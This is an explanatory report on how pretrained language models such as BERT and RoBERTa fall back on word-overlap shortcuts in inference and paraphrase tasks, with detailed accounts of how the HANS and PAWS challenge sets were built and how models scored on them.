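# Robustness of pretrained language models to adversarial and counterexample test sets

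## What are the models, the tasks and the test sets?

A pretrained language model is a neural network that has learned from a large amount of raw text before being trained on a particular task. The best known are BERT and RoBERTa. From 2018 onwards, such models came close to human scores on the standard tests of two skills, judging whether one sentence follows from another and judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Researchers then built other tests of the same skills, using sentence pairs in which an easy cue, often just the words the two sentences share, suggests the wrong answer. On some of these tests the models did worse than random guessing. In this field, robustness means staying accurate when the test examples differ from the training examples in such ways.

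BERT and RoBERTa are old and small by 2026 standards, but much of the research on these test sets used them, and most of the field's vocabulary comes from that research.

### Pretraining and fine-tuning

*BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google, 2018) describes a model trained in two steps. The first, pretraining, needs no labels. A program picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage at random and hides most of them, and the network predicts the originals from the text on both sides. The network also predicts whether one passage followed another in the source. The pretraining text was about 3.3 billion words from books and the English Wikipedia. The pretrained network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the whole passage.

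Fine-tuning, the second step, uses labelled examples of one task. The two sentences of a pair go into the network as a single sequence, with a special marker in front. The vector at that marker, C, has H numbers, 768 in the smaller BERT. A new output layer W, with one row of H weights for each of the K labels, turns it into probabilities:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(CW^{T})$$

A task with three labels adds 2,304 new weights to the 110 million in the smaller pretrained network (the larger one has 340 million). Training then adjusts all the weights, old and new, which takes at most an hour on one of Google's cloud processors. Nearly all of the network is therefore pretrained, but it can learn which properties of a pair decide the label only from the labelled examples.

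Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's architecture but changed how they trained it. They used over 160 GB of text instead of 16 GB, trained in larger batches and dropped the task of judging whether passages follow each other. On MNLI, an inference dataset described below, the larger BERT reached 86.6% and RoBERTa 90.2%. In the paper's stepwise comparison, most of this gain came before any text was added. The new recipe reached 89.0% on BERT's original 16 GB. Adding the extra text raised that to 89.3% for the same number of training steps, and training for five times as many steps raised it to 90.2%. Comparing BERT with RoBERTa therefore doesn't isolate the effect of more text.

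### Two tasks and three training sets

In natural language inference (NLI), a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral").

The first large training set for the task was the Stanford corpus, SNLI, which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) presented in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. They showed paid online workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true, one that might be true and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field" the instructions gave these examples:

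| Label | Example hypothesis |
|---|---|
| Entailment | There are animals outdoors. |
| Neutral | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. |
| Contradiction | The pets are sitting on a couch. |

About 2,500 workers produced 550,152 training pairs this way. Using photo captions also addressed an ambiguity about what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Because each pair was based on one photo, workers could mostly assume that both sentences referred to the same things.

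Captions describe visible scenes in short, plain sentences, which limits what SNLI can test. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) repeated the procedure with premises from ten kinds of written and spoken English, including fiction, telephone calls, travel guides and government reports. The resulting corpus, MultiNLI or MNLI, has 392,702 training pairs from only five of the ten kinds. A "matched" test set covers those five, and a "mismatched" one covers the rest.

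Four more workers labelled each test pair, and the majority of the five votes became the official label. Individual votes agreed with the official label 88.7% of the time. RoBERTa's 90.2% is close to this rate, although the annotators have an advantage because their own votes help decide the label.

In paraphrase identification, a model only has to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing. The usual training set is Quora Question Pairs (QQP), from the question-and-answer website, where users often post the same question in different words. New's *Learning to Understand What People Ask on the Internet* gives an example of two paraphrases, "Should I learn Python or Java first?" and a longer question from someone who has to pick one of the two languages and wants to know where to start. QQP has 364,000 training pairs in the version that Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018) included in *GLUE*,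 a collection of nine language tasks that became the standard benchmark for models like BERT. About 63% of the pairs are not paraphrases.

Less is known about the origin of QQP's labels than about that of the inference sets' labels. According to Quora's announcement, which survives in Baselight's *First Quora Dataset Release*, the first sample held too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, including some pairs of related questions. Theron (2023), in *Contextualizing the Limits of Model & Evaluation Dataset Curation*, looked for a detailed account of the labelling and found none. He cites a check in which an independent reviewer relabelled 200 pairs blind and agreed with Quora on 83.5% of them. RoBERTa matches Quora's labels on 92.2% of held-out pairs. One reviewer and 200 pairs are weak evidence, but the gap suggests that a model can score well on QQP partly by learning Quora's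 labelling habits.

### In-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy

All the model scores so far, apart from any on MNLI's mismatched set, are in-distribution accuracy, meaning that the test examples come from the same collection process as the training examples. Out-of-distribution accuracy uses examples collected in a different way. How much accuracy a model loses on them depends a great deal on what differs between the two sets of examples.

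In Williams and colleagues' baselines, ESIM, a strong neural network from before BERT, scored 72.3% on the matched MNLI test and 72.1% on the mismatched one, so new kinds of text barely lowered its accuracy. RoBERTa also scores 90.2% on both. Yet the same ESIM, trained on MNLI, scored only 60.7% on SNLI, where a copy trained on SNLI scored 86.7%. The mismatched set has new subject matter, but workers wrote its hypotheses under the same instructions as those in the training set, so a model can still exploit any habit of theirs that gives away the label.

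### How shortcuts enter a dataset

A shortcut is a rule that gives the right label for most training examples but is not valid in general. One such rule for NLI is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, illustrate it with two pairs. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", as the rule predicts. "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail "The actor paid the judge", but the rule still predicts entailment. The second pair is a counterexample, an example whose correct label is the opposite of what the shortcut predicts.

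MNLI's training data contains little evidence against the word-overlap shortcut. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training cases that support it and 261 that contradict it, so the shortcut is right in about 89% of the cases where it applies. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"). A model can handle these cases by learning a second shortcut about negation while keeping the first.

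Much of this lopsidedness comes from the way people write sentences on request. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) named the resulting patterns annotation artefacts and measured them by training a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. The classifier used only which words and two-word sequences occurred. Without the premises it could not do inference, so it should have done no better than always giving the most common label.

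| Test set | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.3% | 67.0% |
| MNLI, matched | 35.4% | 53.9% |
| MNLI, mismatched | 35.2% | 52.3% |

The last row shows that the give-away patterns carry over almost completely to the mismatched test, which contains kinds of text absent from the classifier's training data, as expected if the patterns come from the workers' habits and not from the subject matter.

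Gururangan and colleagues traced many of the patterns to how workers wrote the hypotheses. Workers wrote entailed hypotheses by replacing specific words in the caption with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral hypotheses, which are possible but don't follow from the caption, they added a purpose or a cause. For contradictions, they used a negation or said that the people in the picture were asleep, which rules out almost any activity. Length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Also, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others, probably because the quickest way to write a true sentence is to delete part of the caption. Such deletion is one plausible source of the word-overlap shortcut.

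Some of the habits may come from the instructions. The dog example that every SNLI worker read contains "animals", "outdoors" and the purpose clause "to catch a stick", and all of these appear as cues in the finished corpus. This suggests a link, but proving it would require a second round of writing under different instructions.

Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of test in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, with a neural network and on ten datasets. Theirs beat the most common label on six of the ten, with 69.0% on SNLI and about 55% on MNLI. They also scored individual words by the share of a word's occurrences that fall under a given label:

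$$p(l \mid w) = \frac{\mathrm{count}(w, l)}{\mathrm{count}(w)}$$

In the SNLI counts, "Nobody" occurred 52 times, always in a contradiction, and "sleeping" occurred 108 times, 88% of them in contradictions. The network's largest percentage gains over always guessing the most common label came on SNLI and MNLI, the two datasets whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. The network gained nothing on four of the others, where people had only judged existing pairs or a program had converted an older dataset.

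A high hypothesis-only score does not always mean a flaw in the data. One of the ten datasets contains hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can label from general knowledge. But general knowledge does not explain why the word "Nobody" in a hypothesis predicts its label.

Careful construction can prevent classifiers from predicting the label from the hypothesis alone. Experts built a small diagnostic set in *GLUE* by making minimal edits to existing sentences and using each sentence once as premise and once as hypothesis. Hypothesis-only classifiers trained on SNLI and MNLI scored 32.7% and 36.4% on it, close to chance. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) applies the hypothesis-only check with ELECTRA, a later pretrained model. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses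 NLI as a case study of models that reach correct answers through shortcuts.

QQP's shortcut has a different source. Nobody wrote the questions for the dataset, so the shortcut comes from which pairs were included. Theron measured a weak correlation, about 0.21, between word overlap and the label across the whole dataset, but very few pairs with high word overlap are non-paraphrases.

### From available shortcuts to challenge sets

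A hypothesis-only classifier proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a model which sees both sentences relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues tested for this reliance by splitting each test set into "easy" examples, which their classifier had labelled correctly, and "hard" ones, which it had not. The best of three full NLI models from before BERT scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. They concluded that such models depend heavily on artefacts. That is probably right, but the split doesn't prove it, because examples without a give-away word may also be harder for other reasons, and 72.7% is still far above chance.

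A sharper test uses counterexamples. A model that always follows a shortcut will score near zero on counterexamples to it, while one that simply can't tell the classes apart will score near chance. A challenge set is a test set that contains either many counterexamples to a suspected shortcut or pairs that have fooled a model. *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models* (Tu, Lalwani and colleagues, 2020) uses the two best-known sets of the first kind, HANS, which McCoy and colleagues built for inference, and PAWS, which is for paraphrase. A typical PAWS pair has the same words but different meanings: "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

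### Three meanings of "adversarial"

Researchers call such test sets adversarial, but they also use the word for two other things, and results about one often do not apply to another. *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2021) clarifies the usage.

In the sense borrowed from computer vision, an adversarial example is a slightly altered input whose label stays the same. A program such as TextFooler replaces words with near-synonyms until the model's answer changes, and the benchmark AdvGLUE collects altered versions of GLUE examples. If x is the original input and x′ the altered one, a robust model f should give f(x′) = f(x). This assumes that the alteration preserves the label, but the survey reports that this is false for a significant portion of altered examples. This report covers test sets built against a known shortcut and pairs that people write to fool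 a model, not attacks of this kind.

TextFooler tests whether a model changes its prediction when words are replaced with synonyms, which should not matter. Sets built against a shortcut, like HANS and PAWS, test for almost the opposite failure. In PAWS, for example, a model fails if it misses the change in meaning when two words trade places. A model could be steady under synonym swaps precisely because it ignores the details that PAWS tests.

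For the remaining kind of test set, people write pairs, see how a model answers and keep the pairs it gets wrong, as in the dataset Adversarial NLI. This method needs no theory of what the model is doing wrong and can reveal weaknesses that nobody had thought to look for, but the resulting test depends on the model its writers were trying to fool. Wang and colleagues cite Swag as a precedent, a set of sentence-completion questions that its makers used models to help select. Most models did poorly on it when it came out, but BERT nearly solved it soon afterwards.

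## How do models fail on inference pairs that share their words?

When the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, models label nearly every pair "entailment", whether or not that is correct. The best evidence comes from HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), a test set by McCoy and colleagues. It has 30,000 pairs of this kind, and "entailment" is correct for half of them. BERT and three older networks, all trained on MNLI, gave that label to more than 90% of the pairs.

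### Earlier test sets

Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, built inference pairs by taking premises from SNLI's training set and replacing one word or short phrase in each. For example, they paired "The man is holding a saxophone" with "The man is holding an electric guitar", which is a contradiction under SNLI's conventions. Contradictions make up 7,164 of the 8,193 pairs. Three networks from before BERT scored 11 to 33 points lower on these pairs than on the ordinary SNLI test, depending on the network and its training data. People seem to find the new pairs easier, with an estimated accuracy of 94.1% against 87.7% on SNLI.

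A network could fail this test because it relies on word overlap, or because it hasn't learned that a saxophone and a guitar are different instruments. Missing knowledge seems to explain many of the errors. ESIM classified 40.2% of pairs correctly when its training data had no contradiction examples contrasting the two words, and 98.5% when it had at least 100. A version of ESIM with access to WordNet, a database of relations between words, reached 83.5% accuracy on the whole set, compared with 65.6% for plain ESIM.

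Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, lowered the word overlap between premise and hypothesis instead. They added "and true is true" to the end of MNLI hypotheses, which doesn't change the correct label.

*Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference* (McCoy and Linzen, 2018), the pilot study for HANS, avoided the vocabulary problem by introducing no new words. In a typical pair, the premise is "The Knights believed the story was awful" and the hypothesis is "The Knights believed the story". The words and their combinations came from MNLI's training data. On 88 such pairs, none of them entailments, five recurrent networks scored between 3% and 24%, where chance was 50%. Most of the correct answers came on premises with a negation, such as "They heard the tapes are of no importance". When McCoy and Linzen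 deleted the negation words, the scores fell to between 0% and 3%.

### Three nested shortcuts

HANS targets three shortcuts, which McCoy and colleagues call heuristics:

- Lexical overlap: the word-overlap shortcut already described, which ignores the order of the words.
- Subsequence: a premise entails any unbroken run of its words.
- Constituent: a premise entails any run of its words that forms a complete unit in its parse tree, the diagram of how words group into phrases and clauses.

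Each heuristic sometimes works and sometimes fails:

| Heuristic | Works | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctors visited the lawyer. → The lawyer visited the doctors. |
| Subsequence | The artist and the student called the judge. → The student called the judge. | The senator near the lawyer danced. → The lawyer danced. |
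| Constituent | Before the actor slept, the senator ran. → The actor slept. | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. → The actor slept. |

The constituent heuristic is a special case of the subsequence heuristic, because every complete grammatical unit in the premise is an unbroken run of words. The subsequence heuristic is in turn a special case of lexical overlap, because every such run consists of words from the premise. In "The senator near the lawyer danced", the words "the lawyer danced" are adjacent but don't form a unit, because "the lawyer" belongs with "near". A model that follows only the constituent heuristic could reject "The lawyer danced", but one that follows either broader heuristic would accept it.

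The three heuristics also correspond to three ways in which networks of the time represented a sentence. Some treated it as an unordered collection of words, some read it in sequence, and some followed its parse tree. McCoy and colleagues expected each design to be prone to the matching heuristic. They also expected MNLI to encourage all three heuristics because it contains few counterexamples.

### Building the pairs

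For each heuristic, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates in which it gives the right answer and five in which it gives the wrong one. One of the subsequence templates is "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. A program generated 1,000 pairs from each of the 30 templates. The pairs for a broad heuristic never fall under a narrower one, so the three sets of scores are separate. For example, the hypothesis in a lexical overlap pair is never an unbroken run of words from the premise.

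Templates produce repetitive text, but they allow tight control over what a model can use. If HANS paired "The student read the book" with the hypothesis "The book read the student", a model could reject the hypothesis only because books don't read. HANS therefore uses nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either direction, such as "doctor", "lawyer" and "actor" with "see", "call" and "advise".

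As a second control, HANS uses only verbs that occur at least 50 times in MNLI's training set in each of the relevant constructions. Someone who had only seen "believe" with just a noun after it, as in "I believed the man", could hardly be expected to understand "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer".

HANS merges MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" labels into "non-entailment" because some pairs could take either. For example, if the premise is "The actor was helped by the judge" and the hypothesis is "The actor helped the judge", the help could have gone both ways, which suggests "neutral", but the premise also hints that it didn't, which suggests "contradiction". Either answer counts as correct. Picking at random among the three labels would therefore score 67% on the non-entailed half and 33% on the entailed half, which still averages 50%. Merging the labels before training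 instead of afterwards made little difference to the results.

### What the first models did

McCoy and colleagues tested the smaller BERT and one network of each of three older designs. Decomposable Attention has no information about word order, ESIM reads words in sequence, and SPINN receives a parse tree along with the sentence. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Model | MNLI test | HANS, entailed (average) | Not entailed: lexical overlap | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent |
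|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 99 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 95 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 97 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

Nine of the twelve scores on non-entailed pairs are below 10%. Decomposable Attention could not have done much better, because it ignores word order and so receives "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors" as the same input. ESIM receives the word order but did no better. SPINN was the worst of the four on MNLI, yet it beat the other two older networks on the subsequence and constituent pairs, probably because its parse trees mark which words belong together. MNLI accuracy therefore predicts the ranking on HANS poorly.

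BERT's averages combine very uneven results. Many templates come in matching pairs, one entailed and one not. Comparing BERT's scores on the two gives a better idea of what it learned than the non-entailed score alone.

| Construction | Entailed example | Correct | Non-entailed example | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The authors were supported by the tourists. → The tourists supported the authors. | 100% | The senators were helped by the managers. → The senators helped the managers. | 0% |
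| Conjunction | The secretaries saw the scientists and the actors. → The secretaries saw the actors. | 77% | The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists. → The presidents saw the tourists. | 39% |
| Clause after a conjunction such as "because" or "if" | Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. → The banker ran. | 100% | If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced. → The doctor resigned. | 49% |
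| Clause after a verb | The president remembered that the actors performed. → The actors performed. | 99% | The tourists said that the lawyer saw the banker. → The lawyer saw the banker. | 22% |
| Adverb | Certainly the lawyers advised the manager. → The lawyers advised the manager. | 100% | Probably the artists saw the authors. → The artists saw the authors. | 8% |

On passive sentences, BERT answered "entailment" regardless of who did what to whom. It scored 0% on the simplest template, which swaps the subject and object ("The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators").

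BERT's apparent best result among the lexical overlap pairs, 39% on conjunctions, is partly due to BERT being more likely to reject any hypothesis after a conjunction. It rejected 39% of the hypotheses that don't follow and also 23% of those that do, so it distinguished the two kinds only slightly.

BERT's 49% on clauses under "if" and similar words is more impressive. It rejected about half of these clauses and almost none of those under words like "because", so it must have been using the difference between the words. However, it scored 0% on pairs like "If the doctor resigned, the lawyer danced" and "The lawyer danced", where the first sentence doesn't entail the second either. It seems to have learned that the clause right after "if" may be false, without learning that the other clause depends on it.

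BERT also did worse on the subsequence pairs (4%) than on the constituent pairs (16%), even though a model that strictly followed the subsequence heuristic would fail on both. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the subsequence templates may be harder, or that BERT may follow a broad heuristic but have learned exceptions for particular words. The results for "if" fit the second explanation.

### How to read a HANS score

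Later papers often report only one number for HANS, the accuracy over all 30,000 pairs. Because the two halves are equal in size, this overall accuracy A is the average of the accuracy E on entailed pairs and the accuracy N on non-entailed pairs, so

$$A = \frac{E + N}{2}, \qquad N = 2A - E.$$

A model that always answers "entailment" on HANS scores 100% on the entailed half, 0% on the non-entailed half and 50% overall. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) points out that a model that relies on word overlap alone cannot beat chance on HANS. A model that guesses at random also scores 50%, so the overall score doesn't distinguish the two. BERT gave the same answer almost every time, so the paper's description of its performance as only slightly better than chance is accurate for the average but could suggest that BERT was guessing. Descriptions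 of models as "far below chance" on HANS refer to the non-entailed half.

Tu and colleagues report 62.5% accuracy for the smaller BERT, averaged over five training runs. If BERT still got nearly every entailed pair right, it solved only about 25% of the counterexamples. That estimate would rise to 30% if BERT got 95% of the entailed pairs right.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026), a study of automatic methods for finding shortcuts, reran the smaller versions of BERT and RoBERTa on HANS and published the breakdown, which can be used to check the shorthand N ≈ 2A − 100%.

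| Model and source | Overall | 2A − 100% | Reported accuracy on non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, McCoy and colleagues | 55% | 9% | 12% |
| BERT, Ravuru and Srivastava | 52.4% | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, Ravuru and Srivastava | 74.5% | 49% | 50% |

The shorthand works well as long as accuracy on the entailed pairs stays high. It also shows that the overall score understates how much models differ on the counterexamples. BERT's overall scores of 52.4% and 62.5% correspond to about 5% and 25% on the counterexamples. Both overall scores are for the smaller BERT trained on MNLI, but the two teams used different training settings, including up to 5 passes through the data in one case and 20 in the other. Scores also vary between runs with identical settings.

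Accuracy on non-entailed pairs is an average over three different tests, so it can hide large differences between them. Ravuru and Srivastava's RoBERTa scored 74.5% overall and 50% on non-entailed pairs. Within the non-entailed pairs, it got 80.5% of the lexical overlap pairs right, but only 30.2% of the subsequence pairs and 40.7% of the constituent pairs. It mostly took word order into account, but it still accepted most hypotheses copied as a block from the premise.

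### Is HANS just hard, or unnatural?

McCoy and colleagues tested people on HANS to see whether models score low only because its sentences are difficult or strange, such as the premise "The judge by the actor stopped the banker". They recruited 200 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the answers of the 95 who got all ten control items right. Those workers averaged 76%, and three linguists who hadn't heard of the project averaged 97%.

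The linguists' score indicates that the labels are sound and that a careful reader can work them out. The workers' score suggests that HANS is indeed fairly hard for untrained people. For comparison, McCoy and colleagues cite the 92% on MNLI that Nangia and Bowman (2019), in *Human vs. Muppet*, measured with workers from a similar online platform. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the 92% comes from majority votes of five workers and the 76% is an average over individuals. If five people were each right 76% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right about

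$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.76^{k}\,0.24^{5-k} \approx 91\%$$

of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the same difficult sentences, so the true figure for a majority would probably be lower. A fairer benchmark might be the 88.7% rate at which individual votes agreed with MNLI's official labels, which still puts HANS about 13 points behind.

The workers were right on 75% of the entailed pairs and 77% of the non-entailed pairs, whereas BERT was right on 97% of the entailed pairs but only 12% of the non-entailed ones. If the pairs had simply been difficult for BERT, both of its scores would have been closer to chance.

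The selection of workers probably did not produce this balance. Five of the ten control items repeated the premise as the hypothesis, and the other five added "did not". Workers who followed the overlap heuristic, judging purely by shared words, would have passed all ten, so the controls did not screen them out.

People can make the same mistakes as the models, however. In an earlier reading experiment that McCoy and colleagues cite, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then said that Jerry had played the violin. The subsequence pairs include sentences of this type, which lead readers to group the words wrongly at first. An average over all of HANS could hide a human tendency to follow the subsequence heuristic on these sentences.

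BERT failed completely even on some of the most ordinary sentences in the set, such as "The senators mentioned the artist". It also failed in the same direction on a test from *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018), which pairs comparisons like "the cat is not more nasty than the dog" with hypotheses that swap the two animals. When McCoy and colleagues ran BERT on two sets of these pairs, it got every entailed pair right but only 28% and 26% of the others. Many of these sentences are odd too, so the results don't show whether the problem extends to natural text.

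HANS alone also can't show that word overlap causes a model's answers, because all its pairs have high overlap. A model might predict "entailment" for any pair of short sentences about doctors and lawyers, regardless of overlap. The ideal test would reduce the overlap in natural pairs without changing the relation between the sentences, then check whether the model's answer changes.

Ravuru and Srivastava used one language model to rewrite MNLI pairs to remove a surface pattern, such as high overlap, and another to check that the correct label still held. For all three overlap patterns they tested, both BERT and RoBERTa gave "entailment" a significantly lower probability after the rewriting. This suggests that the models rely on shared words in more than just template sentences. However, a human reviewer checked 50 rewritten inference pairs, drawn from all the patterns in the study, and found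 that 5 had drifted from their original label, typically towards "neutral". Where that happened to an entailed pair, a lower probability of entailment was correct.

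## How do models fail on paraphrase pairs that share their words?

Models trained on QQP usually treat two questions with the same words as paraphrases, even when a change in word order has changed the meaning. In *PAWS*, Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) give the example of "Flights from New York to Florida", which means the same as "Flights to Florida from NYC" but not "Flights from Florida to New York", even though the last has exactly the same words as the first. PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, contains 108,463 paraphrase and non-paraphrase pairs with high word overlap, built from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences.

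QQP itself has too few pairs in which both questions have the same words. There are only about 1,000, and 80% of them are paraphrases, such as "Bangkok vs Shanghai?" and "Shanghai vs Bangkok?". Tu and colleagues counted 247 that are not. Word overlap also predicts the label well in the rest of QQP. In *Mind the Trade-off*, Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020) trained a small classifier on measures of overlap alone, and it labeled almost 80% of QQP's training pairs correctly. Always answering "not a paraphrase" would be correct for about 63%.

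### Swapping words

Zhang and colleagues generated pairs in two ways. The first rearranges the words of a real sentence, for example "Can a bad person become good?"

1. A program tags each word with its part of speech, and another marks the names of people, places and organisations, so that "New York" counts as one unit. The sequence of tags becomes a template with one slot per tag.
2. Each slot accepts only words from the original sentence that have the right tag. Here "bad" and "good" are the only words that share a tag, so the two adjective slots have two candidates each and every other slot has one.
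3. A search program fills the slots from left to right, using each word once. A language model trained on a billion words scores the partial sentences for how natural they are, and the program keeps the best 100 at each step (a beam search). In this case only two complete sentences are possible, the original and "Can a good person become bad?"
4. The program compares the best rearrangement s′ with the original s and accepts it if

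$$LM(s') \geq LM(s) - 3.0,$$

where LM is the logarithm of the probability that the language model gives to a sentence. If the logarithms are natural ones, the new sentence may be up to about 20 times less probable than the original.

Only about 3% of candidates passed. For the rest, either no rearrangement fitted the template or the best one scored too low. Zhang and colleagues also removed nearly all pairs that only reordered a list, such as "A and B" and "B and A".

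Annotators then read each new sentence without seeing its source and accepted, corrected or rejected it. They rejected 1,955 of the 16,280 Quora sentences. Five people judged whether each remaining pair was a paraphrase, and the pair was kept only if at least four of them agreed. This rule removed about 12% of the Quora pairs. In one removed pair, the first question asked why 20th-century music is so different from 21st-century music, and the second swapped the two centuries. Only three of the five judges thought the questions differed in meaning. The pair about good and bad people was kept and labeled "not a paraphrase".

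### Back translation and balancing

Swapping words usually changes the meaning, and the judges rejected 67% of the Quora pairs and 88% of the Wikipedia pairs as paraphrases. To obtain more paraphrases, Zhang and colleagues translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, keeping the five best translations in each direction, for up to 25 new versions of each sentence. They kept the versions that used nearly the same words as the original (a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 between word counts). They did not back-translate the Quora questions because the translation systems handled them badly.

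To make sure that enough of these pairs changed the word order, they computed an inversion rate. Draw a line from each word in one sentence to its match in the other. With n lines, the rate is

$$r = \frac{\text{number of pairs of lines that cross}}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

One PAWS pair consists of "The team also toured in Australia in 1953" and "In 1953, the team also toured in Australia". All eight words have a match, and the lines joining the matching words form 28 pairs. The method matches the first "in" of one sentence with the first "in" of the other, so 11 pairs of lines cross, a rate of 0.39. At least half of the selected sentence pairs had to exceed 0.02, which is a low threshold, since a single crossing among ten matched words gives 0.022. Other sentence pairs differ mainly in a synonym, such as "founded" for "formed".

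Five people judged these pairs too, and 94.9% were paraphrases. With only the two methods, a pair's label could largely have been predicted from the method that made it, so Zhang and colleagues also combined the outputs of both. If a back translation means the same as the original sentence and a swapped version does not, the two versions must differ in meaning, and they form a new non-paraphrase pair that needs no further judging. If both versions match the original, they are paraphrases of each other. If neither does, their relation is unknown and the pair is left out.

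The resulting Wikipedia part, PAWS-Wiki, has 65,401 pairs, of which 44.2% are paraphrases. A bag-of-words model trained on PAWS-Wiki scored 55.8%, the same as always answering "not a paraphrase", so the words alone seem to contain no clue to the label.

PAWS-QQP, the Quora part, never went through this balancing. It has 12,665 pairs, of which 31.3% are paraphrases.

### What models trained on QQP did

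Zhang and colleagues trained six models on QQP and tested them on 677 PAWS-QQP pairs held out from training. Three of the models were BERT, ESIM and Decomposable Attention. The others were a bag-of-words model, which compares the words and two-word sequences in the two questions; a BiLSTM, which reads each question in both directions before comparing them; and DIIN, a small network that compares the questions word by word. The ranking score in the last column is the area under the precision-recall curve.

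| Model | QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP accuracy | PAWS-QQP ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0% | 27.1 |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8% | 37.9 |
| ESIM | 85.3% | 38.9% | 26.9 |
| Decomposable Attention | 87.8% | 33.3% | 26.3 |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8% | 32.4 |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5% | 35.1 |

These accuracies are well below 50%, but 50% is the wrong baseline because the two classes are unequal in size. On PAWS-QQP as a whole, always answering "paraphrase" would score about 31% and always answering "not a paraphrase" about 69%.

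Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of paraphrases among the 677 pairs, but later papers allow an estimate. Utama and colleagues found that BERT trained on QQP was right on 96.9% of the paraphrases in PAWS-QQP and 9.8% of the non-paraphrases. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* lists the same model at 34.3% overall on the 677 pairs. If s is the share of paraphrases, then

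$$96.9\,s + 9.8\,(1-s) = 34.3, \qquad s \approx 0.28.$$

The same calculation for a second model that appears in both papers also gives 28%. Giving the same answer for every pair would therefore score about 28% or 72%, depending on the answer. The bag-of-words model scores within a point of 28%, and BERT scores about five points above it.

When the two sentences shared their words, BERT labeled about nine in ten non-paraphrases as paraphrases. On ordinary QQP pairs, the same model was right on 88.4% of the paraphrases and 92.5% of the non-paraphrases, so it overpredicts "paraphrase" only when the words match.

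A stricter cutoff for "paraphrase" would not have let BERT reliably separate true paraphrases from other pairs, because its probabilities rank them only a little better than a random ordering would. The ranking score measures whether true paraphrases receive higher probabilities than other pairs, regardless of the cutoff. A perfect ranking scores 100, a random one scores about the percentage of pairs that are paraphrases, here 28, and BERT scores 35.1.

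ESIM has the highest accuracy in the table, but its ranking score is no better than random. It probably gained accuracy by answering "not a paraphrase" more often, since 72% of the pairs have that label. The same change could explain any improvement on PAWS-QQP from around 30% to as much as 72%, unless a paper also reports accuracy on each class. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, for example, the smaller RoBERTa scored 42.6%, but a BERT without any pretraining scored 40.6%, more than the pretrained BERT's 36.1%. The two BERT scores alone don't show that pretraining made BERT less sensitive to word order.

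### Why PAWS is harder than HANS

BERT also accepted most of the counterexamples in HANS, but the sentences in HANS are much simpler. Tu and colleagues found that the longer sentence of each pair averaged 20.7 words in PAWS-QQP and 9.2 in HANS. Parse trees were also taller in PAWS-QQP, with an average height of 11.4 compared with 7.5. BERT and RoBERTa became less accurate on PAWS-QQP as length and height increased.

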